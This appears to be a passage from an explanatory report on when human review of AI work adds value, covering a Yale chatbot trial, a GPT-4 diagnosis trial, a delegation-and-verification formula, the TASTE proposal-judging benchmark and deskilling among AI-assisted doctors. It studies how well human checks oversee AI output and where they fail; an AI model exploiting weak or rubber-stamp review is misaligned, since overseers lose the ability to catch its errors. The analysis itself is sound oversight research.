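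On analysis and writing tasks, people's grades averaged 3.52 alone and 4.34 with AI. When Merali had the models do these tasks alone, their grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computation used to train them, and the best models scored above 6. But people working with the models averaged about 4.35 whether the model was weak or strong.

Merali interprets this as people lowering the quality of the strongest models' work toward their own level. The trial did not test human review, although some accounts go further than Merali and say that review erased the gains. Participants worked with a chatbot and did not receive a finished answer to approve or correct. They may have asked for help with only part of the task and never seen an answer worth a 6. If they did see one, they had a good reason to submit it, since it would have doubled their pay. The flat trend also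 comes from only 13 models, and failing to detect an improvement is weaker evidence than showing there was none.

The trial shows that giving people a better model doesn't guarantee better finished work. On these tasks, each year of progress in the models cut working time by about 11 percent while grades stayed level, so people worked faster at the same quality. On tasks that needed several software tools, the yearly saving was about 5 percent and could have been chance. But the chatbots had little access to tools, so this result is poor evidence about agents.

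Sánchez describes a similar result in medicine. In a randomized trial, doctors scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while the model alone scored 92 percent. The written cases used in the trial gave both the doctors and the model facts that a doctor in a clinic has to get from the patient, so the trial left out much of what a doctor could have added.

### When a check does more harm than good

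Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give a formula for the quality of delegated work. Let p_a be the chance that the agent gets a task right, p_w the chance that the person would get it right alone, and D the chance that the person detects an error when there is one. The person redoes any task in which they detect an error. The chance that the final result is right is

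p_a + (1 − p_a) × D × p_w

In one of their examples, the agent is right 65 percent of the time and the person 75 percent. If the person delegates the work without checking it, quality falls from 75 percent to 65. The person has to catch 38 percent of the agent's errors to match the quality of their own work. If they catch every error, quality reaches 91 percent.

A check in this formula can only help, because the person never rejects a right answer. Real reviewers sometimes do. If F is the chance that the person rejects a right answer and redoes the task, the check also loses p_a × F × (1 − p_w). It improves the work only if

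(1 − p_a) × D × p_w > p_a × F × (1 − p_w)

The table shows how often a reviewer can wrongly reject good work before the check does more harm than good. It assumes that the reviewer catches 60 percent of errors and gets 75 percent of tasks right when working alone.

| Agent's accuracy | Highest tolerable share of right answers rejected |
|---|---|
| 65% | 97% |
| 80% | 45% |
| 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 1.8% |

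A reviewer of a weak agent can reject nearly all of its good answers and still improve the work. But if the agent is 99 percent accurate, the same reviewer makes the work worse by rejecting one right answer in 50. This may have happened to people working with the strongest models in the Yale trial, though they were editing and writing rather than accepting or rejecting answers.

The risk that a reviewer will introduce an error depends on what the reviewer does after rejecting an answer. A radiologist who suspects cancer calls the patient back for more tests, and a programmer who suspects a bug can write a test for it. A false alarm then takes time but doesn't replace a right answer with a wrong one. Firms can therefore keep a check useful for longer by having reviewers investigate their doubts before changing anything.

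Huang and colleagues also explain why people may check less than their employer would want. In their example, getting a task right instead of wrong is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the employer, which bears only 30 percent of the burden of the worker's effort. Even a worker who isn't careless, but weighs effort against reward, will therefore stop checking too soon for the employer. As output piles up, approving it unread becomes more tempting. In the model, a better agent can even lower quality, because some workers respond by delegating tasks that they then barely check.

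### Judging research proposals

Some work has no answer that a checker could look up. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 model-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

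The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal in 60 percent of pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. None of the other models tested did clearly better than guessing. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and the human estimate by almost as much.

On these clear cases, replacing a human judge with Fable 5 would raise disagreements from about 23 in 100 to 40. An ordinary choice between proposals is much less clear. Baig and colleagues found that before discussion, researchers' preferences agreed with those of held-out colleagues only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. One expert's approval therefore shows little about what another would think. Several researchers can also like a project that would fail, so agreement doesn't show that they are right.

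Each researcher had already spent 18 minutes on a set of three proposals, and discussion added about 12 more. It did not raise overall agreement, which was 49 percent afterward. But researchers who were strongly confident after discussion, about a fifth of the total, agreed with their colleagues 68 percent of the time. Confidence was some guide to reliability here, whereas people checking the browser agent became more confident in wrong answers.

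Models may learn this kind of judgment. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes models trained on scientists' ratings of research ideas. The biology model picked the preferred idea 62 to 69 percent of the time, depending on whether scientists had rated feasibility, probability or novelty. Scientists agreed with one another 61 percent of the time, and existing automated evaluators performed near chance. A model trained this way could take over some early screening, but it would also learn any mistakes that scientists tend to share.

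### Where a human check adds value

These experiments differ too much to compare their numbers directly. The table lists the features of each kind of work that seem to matter most.

| Work | Can a checker see the errors? | Does the right answer become known? | What can the person add? | Role of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mammograms | Usually | Often, within two years | A trained second look | Decision aid |
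| Answering questions from the web | About half the time | Yes, if someone repeats the search | Their own circumstances and wishes | Agent |
| Writing business reports | Not tested | No, only graders' opinions | Knowledge of the firm, which the trial left out | Chatbot |
| Choosing research proposals | Experts often disagree | Seldom, and only after the research | Research experience | Judge |

Cutting the time people spend checking is safest where the right answers later become known, because a firm can then find out whether quality has fallen. It could copy the Swedish trial by choosing at random which items get a lighter check and later comparing the errors that surface in each group. A few hundred items may be enough to detect a change in common errors, but for rare and serious ones the firm would need another safeguard, such as the ability to undo the work.

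Right answers can stay unknown even when someone could in principle find them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 scientific research systems. Developers had released the code for 83 percent of them, but only 38 percent came with the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run. The paper ranks formal proof checkers as the strongest form of verification, followed by executable tests and physical experiments, and places human judgment near the bottom with models' opinions.

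That ranking fits work with a fixed goal, but leaves out what only the person knows. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay less. Only two of the 12 participants noticed. A proof checker or second model could not have corrected this without knowing where the family lived, but the participant could have corrected it in seconds if the agent had asked. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also saw people change their minds about what they wanted after seeing partial results. In such cases, a short question during the work may help more than a long inspection afterward.

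A useful check may become less useful over time, because people can lose the skill it depends on. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who had begun routinely using AI in colonoscopies to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent before the change to 22.4 percent after it. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. A firm that employs people to catch its agents' mistakes could test for the same decline by occasionally having them do the work unaided.
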